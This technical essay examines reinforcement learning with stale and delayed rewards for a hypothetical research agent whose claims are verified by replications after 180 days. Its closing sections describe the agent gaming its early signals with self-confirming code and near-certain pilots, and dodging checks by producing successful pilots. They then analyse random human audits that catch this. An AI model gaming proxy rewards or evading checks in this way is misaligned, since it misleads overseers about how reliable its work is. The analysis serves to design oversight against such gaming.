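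An agent can retrain its reward predictor from time to time on the old labels, using importance weights that emphasise outputs the current policy would produce. This requires no new labels, and it improved the final policy in tests on summaries and chatbot replies. But the bound on the predictor's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight is 4, the agent needs about 16 times as many labels for the same guarantee as it would if every weight were 1.

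An agent can also combine a predictor with weighting. Suppose the predictor gives A's claims a 55% chance of success and B's 50%, which implies 54% for the current policy. On the old claims, its predictions were five points too low for A and correct for B. Weighting those errors adds four points, which brings the estimate to the correct 58%. Statisticians call this method doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are. Sachdeva and colleagues considered using predictions only for actions the old policy never took, but found that limiting the new policy's reliance on such actions worked particularly well.

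**Updating a strategy's success rate** is the simplest use. In the example, the old claims give 12 successes out of 20 for A and 40 out of 80 for B, so the estimated success rates are 60% and 50%. These estimates need no weights, because it doesn't matter how often the old policy chose each strategy. The current policy's estimated success rate is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. This is the bandit model again, and its results on delay apply as long as the strategies themselves stay the same.

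A new base model may carry out the same strategy better or worse than the old one. If its success rate with A could easily differ from the old model's by five points in either direction, old verdicts can't give a more precise estimate of the new rate than that, however many there are. About 96 new verdicts would give the same precision, so 3,600 old ones are no more informative about the new rate than 96 new ones. The ranking of A and B may still hold after the rates change. For example, if the new model is five points better with every strategy, A still beats B by ten points.

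**Discarding** makes sense when the policy has changed so much that a reward would add more noise than information. Hu and colleagues measure the divergence between each token's probability when the agent wrote it and its probability now, then average this over the attempt. If the average exceeds a limit, 0.05 by default, they drop the whole attempt, because removing single tokens would leave the rest in situations the current policy seldom meets. A token whose probability has fallen from 50% to 40% has a divergence of 0.02, and a fall from 50% to 30% gives 0.09.

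Dropping rewards by age instead would bring back the bias towards fast verdicts. Discarding rewards is also expensive. At the average price of the cancer biology replications, the 3,600 verdicts pending when a developer replaces the base model would cost about $189 million, though they would still show which claims hold up even if the new agent learned nothing from them.

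## How stale can rewards be before training gets worse?

Developers have trained language models on answers written up to 1,000 policy updates earlier with little or no loss of accuracy. Without suitable corrections, however, training has collapsed on answers fewer than ten updates old. The invented agent's verdicts arrive after 180 updates if it updates daily and after 4,320 if it updates hourly, so the experiments with large lags are the most relevant to replication.

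### Why language models train on old answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly writes answers to a batch of questions, and the system then scores the answers and updates the model. *DORA* reports that writing the answers takes 50% to 80% of training time, largely because a few are very long. In one of its runs, the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average had 3,536, so machines that waited for the longest one would be idle most of the time.

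Asynchronous systems avoid this by having some machines write answers while others update the model. The machines writing answers receive the updated model only from time to time, so an answer may come from a version several updates old. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97 seconds per update when the system waited for every answer and 26 seconds when it did not.

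Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, within clipping limits like those of PPO.

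### Lags of a few versions

*DORA* describes training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics for 100 steps, with the lag limited to one or three versions. Both runs stayed close to a run without lag, though the model learned somewhat more slowly with the three-version limit.

In the logs, fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time, and answers one version old were right 55.6% of the time. The older answers were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015. Hard problems take longer to answer, so the model is more likely to change before the answer is finished. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in accuracy was at most 0.62 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because *DORA* defines difficulty by the share of right answers, which is also what it compares. The training curves are better evidence that a small lag does little harm.

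In other experiments, staleness did more harm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base with 4 to 16 updates per batch of answers. Average accuracy fell as the number of updates rose, for every algorithm tested. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a lag of up to about 8 updates. The model's best average accuracy within 300 steps was 36%, compared with 41% without lag. A smaller model that ran code while it reasoned reached 29% with lag and 45% without.

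### When training collapses

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which ordinary GRPO breaks down. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The machines writing the answers received the latest model every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so they were never more than 31 updates behind. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ in the main tests.

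Runs collapsed when the product of the learning rate and the interval between new versions was too large. All runs with a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, and all those with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore requires halving the learning rate.

The time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, η:

updates before collapse ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ this gives 32 updates, and at 10⁻⁷ it gives 320. Qwen3-8B, which the team tested only at an interval of 16, lasted twice as long.

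Song and colleagues suggest that the error in each update grows with the distance the policy has moved since it generated the answers. If the error pushes the policy further in the same direction, the movement sustains itself. The policy then drifts until the updates stop being reliable, which happens once the learning rate summed over updates reaches a roughly fixed total.

Runs that eventually collapse can improve for a while first, so early progress doesn't prove that a run is stable. Lowering the learning rate may also only delay the collapse. To check, the team ran four configurations with slightly lower learning rates for about 1,400 updates, more than twice the formula's estimate of how long an unstable run lasts, and none collapsed.

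The largest average lag in these runs was 15.5 updates. If the same rule held for a constant lag of 180, the learning rate would need to be about 7 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly 1/140 of the 10⁻⁶ that Li and colleagues used. The invented agent can make 1,645 daily updates between its first verdict and the end of the five years. At the smaller learning rate, these would add up to about 12 updates at 10⁻⁶, so plain GRPO would hardly train the agent.

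But the threshold varies greatly between set-ups. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics with uncorrected GRPO and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. With an interval of 64 updates, the product was 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, but accuracy was still 74% to 78% after 100 updates. With an interval of 96, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74%, then fell to between 10% and 28%. Importance weights capped at 2 prevented the fall, and accuracy ended at 76% to 79%.

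Pan had meant the uncorrected runs to use clipping, but the software compared the current policy with itself instead of with the version that had written the answers, so the ratio was always 1 and the clipping never took effect. In another test, a queue repeated the first batch for 33 updates, and the reward later fell to zero. The same method learned steadily at the same lag of 32 when every update used a new batch.

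Some failures blamed on old data may therefore have other causes. A research agent could run into the second problem soon after day 180 if it trained repeatedly on its first few verdicts.

### Training through larger lags

Ordinary clipping sets the same limits for every token, although most tokens' probabilities change little between the old version of the model and the current one. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called a staleness-adaptive trust region, which tightens the limits only for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. The threshold is the amount of change that 90% of tokens in the batch stay within. If the usual limit is 20%, it shrinks to about 10% for a token just past the threshold and to 4% for one that has changed twice as much. The tighter limit blocks only updates that would move the token's probability further from its old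 value.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained at lags of 1 and 8 training steps. At a lag of 8, plain GRPO and a variant called GSPO both collapsed late in training, while the versions with adaptive limits did not. The best version scored 34.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 35.8% at a lag of 1.

That version also used routing replay, which makes training use the same parts of the model that generated the answer. Routing replay without adaptive limits also prevented the collapse. The test has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so one percentage point is only two or three answers.

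Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, tested a much larger lag by storing each answer for 256 updates before training on it. Plain GRPO learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy than with fresh answers. When they removed the clipping, the model at first did much better, sometimes as well as with fresh answers, but later collapsed. The old answers still contained useful information, and clipping had discarded much of it. Clipping mostly affected tokens where the model had been unsure what to write next, which tend to be the ones it learns most from.

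Their method, M2PO, limits the average change across a batch. With r for a token's importance weight, it calculates

M₂ = the average of (ln r)²

over the tokens whose updates would move them further from the old policy. If M₂ exceeds 0.04, M2PO leaves out the most extreme tokens one at a time until it no longer does. A batch in which every ratio was 1.22 would just meet the limit. M2PO left out only 0.06% of tokens, while ordinary clipping affected 1.22%. Across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it matched training on fresh answers even though every answer after the initial phase was at least 256 updates old.

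Other teams' tests of M2PO gave mixed results. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, with a lag of only about 8, M2PO scored 2 points below training without lag on mathematics and 6 points below on the tasks with code. It did better in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026), which compared several methods at lags of up to 1,023. On four of the five models, M2PO scored at most 1.4 points below standard GRPO with a lag of at most 3, and it scored higher on the fifth. Plain GRPO with the large lag lost between 4 and 9 points.

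Tian and colleagues also proposed a method called μ-GRPO. The model generates a very large set of answers, trains on it for 1,024 updates, then generates a new set. μ-GRPO cut training time by about a third. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and scored 2 points lower on the fifth.

The method widens the clipping limits, so a token's probability can grow fivefold. It also drops a below-average answer if any of its tokens is now less than one ten-thousandth as likely as when the model wrote it. Ignoring the text after those tokens prevented collapse, but ignoring only the tokens themselves did not. The current policy would almost never reach that text. Hu and colleagues drop whole attempts for the same reason.

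Tian and colleagues then varied the lag for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over 4,096 updates. Average accuracy was 48.0% when the model generated new answers every 1,024 updates, 46.1% when it did so every 2,048, and 45.7% when it generated all the answers before training began. Standard GRPO reached 47.3%.

These figures come from the best version found by testing every 200 updates. In the run with a single set of answers, the best version may have appeared long before the lag reached its maximum.

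### Where the lag builds up

Li and colleagues divided the lag into updates made while the model is writing an answer and updates made while the finished answer waits for training. When the model wrote answers faster than the trainer could use them, finished answers piled up, so the lag from waiting grew while the lag from writing stayed fairly stable.

The PACE method discards surplus answers. If 200 finished answers are waiting and the target is 150, it aims to reject a quarter. It rejects the longest-waiting answers first, but it also counts lag from model updates made while an answer was being written if the model's probabilities for the text have changed a lot. Counting all those updates equally would penalise long answers, which often belong to hard problems.

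PACE reached 41.3% on mathematics, about the same as training without lag, and 47.9% on the tasks with code, almost 3 points better. An update took 28 seconds, 2 seconds more than without the filter.

Nearly all of a research agent's lag comes from waiting for replication. The invented agent finishes a claim in a little over an hour and then waits 180 days. If claims spend part of that time in a queue, the agent could withdraw some of its oldest unchecked claims before anyone pays to replicate them. This would shorten the queue but not the time each replication takes.

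### How the experiments compare with a 180-day wait

These experiments measure lag in different units. Each DORA version covers 16 updates, so a lag of three versions can mean up to 63 updates. The table converts the lags to updates where possible.

| Experiment | Models | Largest lag (updates) | Best result at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 4B | About 8 | As good as no lag, or better |
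| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 training steps | 1 point below a lag of 1 |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 1B and 3B | 31 | Stable at low learning rates |
| *DORA* | Qwen2.5-32B | 63 | Slightly slower learning |
| Pan | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 95 | Stable for 100 updates |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six models, 1.7B to 32B | 259 | As good as fresh answers |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,095 | 1.6 points below standard GRPO |

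Only the last two reach a lag of 180. Zheng and colleagues match daily updates more closely because they kept the lag nearly constant, as it would be if verdicts always took 180 days. In the runs by Song, Pan and Tian and their colleagues, the lag started at zero and rose until the model wrote new answers, so the average lag was half the maximum.

No experiment reached a lag of 4,320, the figure for hourly updates. The longest run by Tian and colleagues came close, but only in its last few updates.

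Hourly updates need not be harder than daily ones, however. If each update is 24 times smaller, the policy moves about as far in 180 days either way. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a longer interval requires a proportionally lower learning rate. It also fits He and colleagues' bound, which depends on the lag as a share of the whole run. That share is a tenth for the invented agent and a quarter in Tian and colleagues' main runs. But with 20 verdicts a day, each hourly update would have less than one new verdict on average, so hourly updates make sense only for a faster agent.

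The amount of data may be a bigger obstacle than the lag. In one test, Tian and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of about 322,000 scored answers, almost nine times the number of claims the invented agent makes in five years. Dividing the set into small batches gave 1,259 updates and an accuracy of 44.2%, while larger batches gave 157 updates and 41.9%. The benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from the extra lag. An agent with few verdicts might also gain from small batches, although they make each update noisier.

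### Old answers and late verdicts

In these training systems the whole sample is old, including its score, whereas a replication verdict is a new fact about an old claim. The update is calculated the same way in both cases, from the answer, its reward, and the old and current probabilities. A score that arrives after 256 updates therefore has the same effect as one stored for 256 updates, so the results on lag carry over in this respect.

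But a developer can easily replace stale mathematics answers, because the current model can write new ones and a computer can score them almost immediately. A research agent has to wait another 180 days for new verdicts. With GRPO groups of eight, the invented agent's 20 daily verdicts would also cover only two or three research questions.

Replications can also be wrong, whereas a computer rarely makes a mistake when it checks a final answer in mathematics. Research projects are also much longer than mathematics answers. The results from Li and colleagues suggest that lag does more harm on longer tasks, since uncorrected lag lowered scores by 16 points on the tasks with code and by 5 on plain mathematics. The two tests used different models, though, so task length may not explain the whole difference.

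### Training on events that have already happened

Models can be trained to forecast events whose outcomes take weeks or months to become known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes noisy and delayed outcomes as a major difficulty for this kind of training. Developers can avoid the delay by using events whose outcomes are already known and hiding from the model everything published after a chosen date. The system scores each forecast as soon as the model makes it during training, so the version lag is close to zero even if the event took months to resolve.

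In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell by half. It also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and filtered out search results published after each question's cutoff date. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO in a single pass through these questions, using the Brier score as the reward. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the average number of searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model made better forecasts than the four leading models they tested,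 including Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

One outcome can also be used to score several forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model on forecasts of the same event from different dates, each based only on what was known at the time. In a research project, one replication result could be used to score the predictions the agent made after the design, the analysis and the final report. *AlphaBet* also cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, as GRPO does, can make a model overconfident when outcomes are partly random, as replication results are.

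The method works for forecasting because any new forecast of a past event can be scored against the known outcome. It could therefore train an agent to predict which existing claims will replicate, using past replications with the results hidden. But if the agent designs a new experiment and makes a new claim, there is no past outcome to score that claim against, so someone still has to replicate it.

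## When can early signals stand in for the verdict?

An early signal can stand in for the verdict if the agent has learned how often claims with that signal replicate, and if that rate stays the same. The signal could come from rerunning the code the next day or from a small pilot replication. The agent would need a first set of verdicts to learn these rates, but after that it could judge a new claim within days. This stops working if the agent learns to improve its signals without making its claims more reliable.

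Suppose the invented agent sees one of five signals soon after each claim. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Early signal | Share of such claims that replicate | Best strategy's claims | Other strategies' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fails | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Code runs, results differ | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Results match, pilot fails | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Results match, pilot unclear | 60% | 35% | 25% |
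| Results match, pilot succeeds | 80% | 40% | 30% |

The second column shows how the signal relates to the verdict. Weighting its values by how often each signal occurs under each strategy, then adding them up, gives the strategies' usual success rates of 60% and 50%.

An agent that knows how signals relate to verdicts can estimate these rates from signals alone. It also needs fewer claims, because a probability inferred from a signal, such as 60%, is less noisy than a verdict of 0 or 1. Distinguishing a 60% strategy from a 50% one would take just under 400 verdicts on each, but fewer than 100 signals on each would do it equally reliably. If the agent used all ten strategies equally, it could collect those signals in about seven weeks.

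### What a fixed link saves

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much such signals can reduce regret. In their model, the learner sees one of S signal values immediately and the reward d rounds later. The strategy affects the reward only through the signal, so a successful pilot must mean the same thing whichever strategy produced the claim. Ignoring logarithms, the best possible worst-case regret is of the order of

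√((K + min(S, d)) × T) if the link is fixed, and

√((K + d) × T) if the link can change in any way.

The second formula is the same as for a learner with no signals. With a fixed link, signals help when they have fewer possible values than there are rounds of delay. For the invented agent, with K = 10, S = 5, d = 3,600 and T = 36,500, the first formula gives about 740 lost successes and the second about 11,480. The fixed-link result holds however the strategies' mixes of signals change from round to round.

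However, the first formula omits a term that matters greatly over five years. Esposito and colleagues also proved that, when the mixes can change in any way, no method can avoid a loss on the order of d√S or √(dT), whichever is smaller. For the invented agent, d√S is about 8,050, more than ten times the figure from the first formula. That formula becomes accurate only when T exceeds about d², or 13 million claims, which would take the agent almost 1,800 years.

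Their method, MetaBIO, shows where the extra term comes from. It works on top of an ordinary learner for delayed rewards. If MetaBIO already has at least d verdicts on earlier claims with the same signal as a new claim, it gives the learner the average of those verdicts as soon as the new signal arrives, with a small allowance for chance. If it has fewer, the learner waits for the real verdict. The invented agent would need 3,600 verdicts for each of the five signals, or 18,000 in all. Even if the signals were equally common, it would not have them until day 1,080.

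That threshold is conservative, since 400 verdicts are enough to estimate a signal's replication rate to within about five percentage points. But any method incurs some regret while learning how signals relate to verdicts. The table compares the delay terms in the upper bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Case | No signal, √(dT) | Five signals with a fixed link, √S × (√T + d) |
|---|---|---|
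| One-day wait, five years | 850 | 470 |
| 30-day wait, five years | 4,680 | 1,770 |
| 180-day wait, five years | 11,460 | 8,480 |
| 180-day wait, 50 years | 36,250 | 9,400 |

The signals reduce the delay term by about a quarter over five years and by almost three quarters over 50 years, because the agent has to learn the link only once. But with a 180-day wait and a five-year project, ten or more possible signals would give no better guarantee than using no signals. A second version of the method, MetaAdaBIO, therefore starts without the signals and uses them only once the accumulated delay is large enough to justify it.

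With the published constants, the guarantee again exceeds 36,500. In simulations with three signals and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO did much better than the same learner without signals. Those runs lasted 10,000 rounds, far longer relative to the delay than the invented agent's project.

### When strategies change but the link doesn't

Vernade and colleagues' method avoids another full wait after every abrupt change. It uses only recent claims to estimate how often each strategy produces each signal, and every verdict so far to estimate the link between signals and verdicts. If the best strategy stops working, its signals get worse within days and the agent can switch without waiting for new verdicts.

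The delay term in their bound is S × d, however many times the strategies change. Without signals, a learner's delay term is d for each stable period. The guarantee with signals is therefore better only if there are more stable periods than signals. With five signals, the invented agent would need at least six stable periods, so its strategies would have to change at least five times in five years.

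In simulations, the advantage appeared sooner. Vernade and colleagues simulated a problem with four strategies and three signals over 8,000 rounds, with three changes and delays of up to 1,000 rounds. Their method outperformed two versions of UCB that ignored the signals. With long delays, UCB kept losing at a steady rate even when it was given the exact time of each change.

### Sixty days of podcast listening

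Spotify has used early signals to estimate a reward that takes 60 days to arrive. It wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to, but a new show has no 60-day record. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that updates its estimate of a show's long-term appeal every day, based on whether listeners return. The model learns from older shows how early listening relates to the 60-day total.

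Zhang and colleagues first simulated the choice among 200 shows using real listening records. A learner that waited for the full 60 days lost a lot at first and then improved. One that used only whether people came back the next day kept losing at a steady rate. The learner that combined all the signals so far did only slightly worse than one that saw the 60-day result immediately. But when they removed what the combined-signal learner had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as the learner that waited.

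An experiment on Spotify's app then ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Each user saw a shelf of podcasts that were new to them, ordered by one of two rankings. The control ranking learned only from completed 60-day records, while the other also learned from partial ones.

| Change compared with the control ranking | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Times a recommendation appeared on screen | +2% | No change |
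| First listens per appearance | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per appearance | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per appearance | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Spotify later adopted the method for all users. The version in the experiment didn't deliberately explore uncertain shows, so the gains came from better predictions, not a better bandit algorithm.

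These daily signals were already part of the reward, which was the number of days on which someone listened. Research signals may lack this advantage. The closest equivalent would be interim data from the replication itself, such as results from the first 20 of 100 participants. A rerun of the original code and a model that predicts verdicts from the text of a claim both measure something else. A research agent also has some control over its own signals, whereas Spotify's ranking system couldn't make a show's early figures look better than its later ones.

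### Clinical trials with late results

Clinical trials that shift new patients towards the treatment that is doing better have the same problem when results are slow. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (2025) uses the example of a Tanzanian trial of cash incentives for people with HIV. The viral load test was due after six months of treatment, and some patients' results came even later because they missed their appointments.

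*Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure* (Williamson, Jacko and Jaki, 2022) describes a depression treatment trial whose main outcome was the change in a standard depression score after about eight weeks. The trial adjusted its allocation of patients using a yes-or-no outcome that doctors could observe sooner, but still judged the treatments by the eight-week score. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* describes work by Kim and colleagues in which using a short-term predictor to fill in late outcomes improved an adaptive design.

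Trials can often adapt without early signals if enough results arrive in time. In simulations, Williamson and colleagues found that adapting brought no benefit when every result took about as long as the trial. When the delays were random, adapting helped patients even if the average delay was longer than the trial, because some results still came early. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) reports that delays have essentially no effect on a trial's power to detect a difference if over 60% of results are in by the end of recruitment. The invented agent would have 90% of its verdicts by the end of five years. With the average lag of the cancer biology project, it would have 24%, so early signals would be worth much more in that case.

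### When the link can change

A signal observed today is useful only if the agent can still use old verdicts to interpret it. If the relationship between signals and verdicts can change arbitrarily, the agent has to wait for verdicts on today's claims before it can interpret today's signals, and by then the relationship may have changed again.

Esposito and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which one strategy always produces one signal and all the others always produce another. The agent learns nothing from the signal because it already knows which strategy it used. It therefore faces an ordinary choice between two options with delayed rewards, where the usual loss of order √(dT) is unavoidable.

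Slow drift does less damage. *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits* (Baghi, 2026) measures drift by squaring the largest change in any strategy's success rate over one wait and adding up the squares over all rounds. If the total is E, every method has a worst-case loss of at least the order of √(dE), even if it knows the exact success rates from d rounds ago. If the invented agent's success rates shifted by five percentage points every 180 days, E would be 36,500 × 0.05², or about 91, and the worst-case loss would be at least of the order of 570 successes. It is an open question whether one algorithm can exploit both slow drift and the signals.

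Signals can also help without a fixed link. If the agent knows how often each strategy produces each signal, it can apply a verdict to every strategy that could have produced the same signal. Baghi replaces the number of strategies in the regret bound with a measure of how much their signals differ. For the ten strategies in the first table, this cuts the exploration term from about 604 to 44, but the delay term stays at 11,460, so the invented agent would gain little. Baghi also compared the method with a tuned version of Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm in simulations with 200 strategies and six signals. The method's regret was 68% lower when the delay was 10 rounds and 31% lower when it was 200.

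### How gaming breaks the link

Suppose the agent's training rewards it for good signals. When it uses one of the weaker strategies, it learns to write code that always reproduces its own numbers and to propose pilots that are almost sure to succeed. Claims that used to fall into the two worst categories now get the best signal, but they are no more likely to replicate than before.

That strategy now gets the best signal on 55% of its claims instead of 30%. The old link implies a success rate of 67%, but the actual rate is still 50%. The agent therefore prefers it to the best strategy and loses 10 successes per 100 claims. It submits 3,600 claims before the first verdict on a gamed claim arrives, so it loses 360 successes. That is more than the 324 it would lose because of the delay if it had no signals and the strategies kept their value.

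Vernade and colleagues tested a similar failure by making the reward not depend on the signal in some rounds. When they did this in 10% of rounds, their method still did about as well as UCB, which doesn't use signals. At 30%, their method failed if those rounds changed which strategy was best, while UCB still learned which was best. In a changing environment with a delay of 500 rounds, their method outperformed UCB when the reward rarely stopped depending on the signal, but no method they tested worked once this happened in half the rounds.

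The theorems support only part of the argument about gaming. Esposito and colleagues proved how much a changing link can hurt a learner, but not that training would change the link. That prediction is plausible, since Ackermann and colleagues saw predicted scores rise while real quality stagnated or fell. Gaming may be milder than the worst case, but the theorems don't cover it directly, because they assume the environment doesn't react to the learner, and gaming is such a reaction.

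### How many verdicts are still needed

Collecting more early signals can't reveal whether they are biased toward the wrong strategy. In *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a cheap score, such as a language model's rating, that may overrate some strategies more than others. They proved that for any method using only these scores, there are two cases that produce identical scores but have different best strategies. In at least one of them, the method must pick the wrong strategy at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

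The agent therefore has to keep collecting verdicts on a random sample of claims. The sample size it needs depends on how much the link has changed. The next table assumes that half of all claims get the best signal and that such claims used to replicate 80% of the time. It shows how long after the gaming starts an ordinary significance test would have a four in five chance of detecting a fall in that rate. These times include the 180-day wait.

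| New replication rate | Verdicts needed | Day of detection, one check a day | Day of detection, 20 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, as in the example | 15 | 210 | 182 |
| 70% | 137 | 454 | 194 |
| 75% | 527 | 1,234 | 233 |

One check a day catches blatant gaming almost as well as checking everything, because most of the delay is the wait for the first verdict. At the price of the cancer biology replications, daily checks would cost about $96 million over five years instead of $1.9 billion. Subtle gaming could go unnoticed for years at that rate, but it does less harm. A fall from 80% to 75% on half the claims makes a strategy look only 2.5 points better than it is, which isn't enough to reverse a ten-point gap.

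These calculations cover one invented case and assume that the agent games all its strategies equally. If it might game only some, each strategy's link needs its own checks. Ten strategies with five signals each have 50 replication rates to monitor, and one check a day would give an average of only about 33 verdicts per rate over the whole project.

Random checks can also correct the estimates directly, without a separate test for gaming. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, give each claim the value

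prediction + (verdict − prediction) / (probability of a check)

if someone checks it, and the prediction alone otherwise. Suppose the old link predicts 0.8 for a claim and one claim in 20 gets a check. A success then counts as 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8 and a failure as 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2. If such claims now replicate 49% of the time, the average over checked and unchecked claims is exactly 0.49. As with other doubly robust estimates, correct weights make up for a wrong prediction, but rare checks add noise.

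Lee and Kosorok proved how much this noise can increase regret. If the learner can check only B of its T choices, its regret is at most about 1 + √(T/B) times the usual amount, ignoring logarithms, and no method can avoid the factor √(T/B). Checking 5% of claims gives a bound 2.7 times as large as checking all of them. The guarantee doesn't require the link between early signals and verdicts to be correct or fixed. But in their model a verdict arrives as soon as the learner asks for it, so the theorem doesn't cover sparse checks combined with a 180-day wait.

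Other work on biased scores supports relying on random checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes tests in which people checked 5% to 15% of the items that AI judges had scored. The error guarantees held in separate tests where the judges were biased, shared most of their errors, or all failed on the same 8% of items. Inaccurate judges only increased the number of human checks needed. Ao and colleagues report overall savings of 70% to 90% in simulations, but their basic simulation gave every strategy the same bias, which wouldn't change how the strategies ranked.

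But an agent that doesn't trust the link saves much less. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) uses predicted rewards only to reduce the noise in real ones. However biased the predictions are, the regret bound is never worse than the best possible without them. In the example with five signals, this would cut the number of verdicts the agent needs by at most about a quarter, and it would still have to wait 180 days for each of the rest. A trusted link would cut the number of observations it needs by three quarters and remove the wait.

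The learner can also use the signals to decide which claims to check. Lee and Kosorok's method favours claims whose verdict could change the choice of strategy and whose signal leaves the result uncertain. They tested it on records of people watching short videos. The signal was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the reward was the share of the video they watched. Using the signal to choose the checks helped most when the learner could check 4% to 8% of outcomes. With fewer checks, the learner had used most of them before it could tell which outcomes were worth checking. With more checks, it mattered less which outcomes the learner chose.

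This kind of selection gives a research agent a new way to game the system. If claims with a successful pilot are rarely checked, the agent can avoid checks by producing successful pilots. Lee and Kosorok's method sets a minimum probability of a check, before the signal arrives, for every claim that could affect the choice of strategy. A replication scheme would need a similar minimum, high enough to detect gaming among the claims with the best signals.
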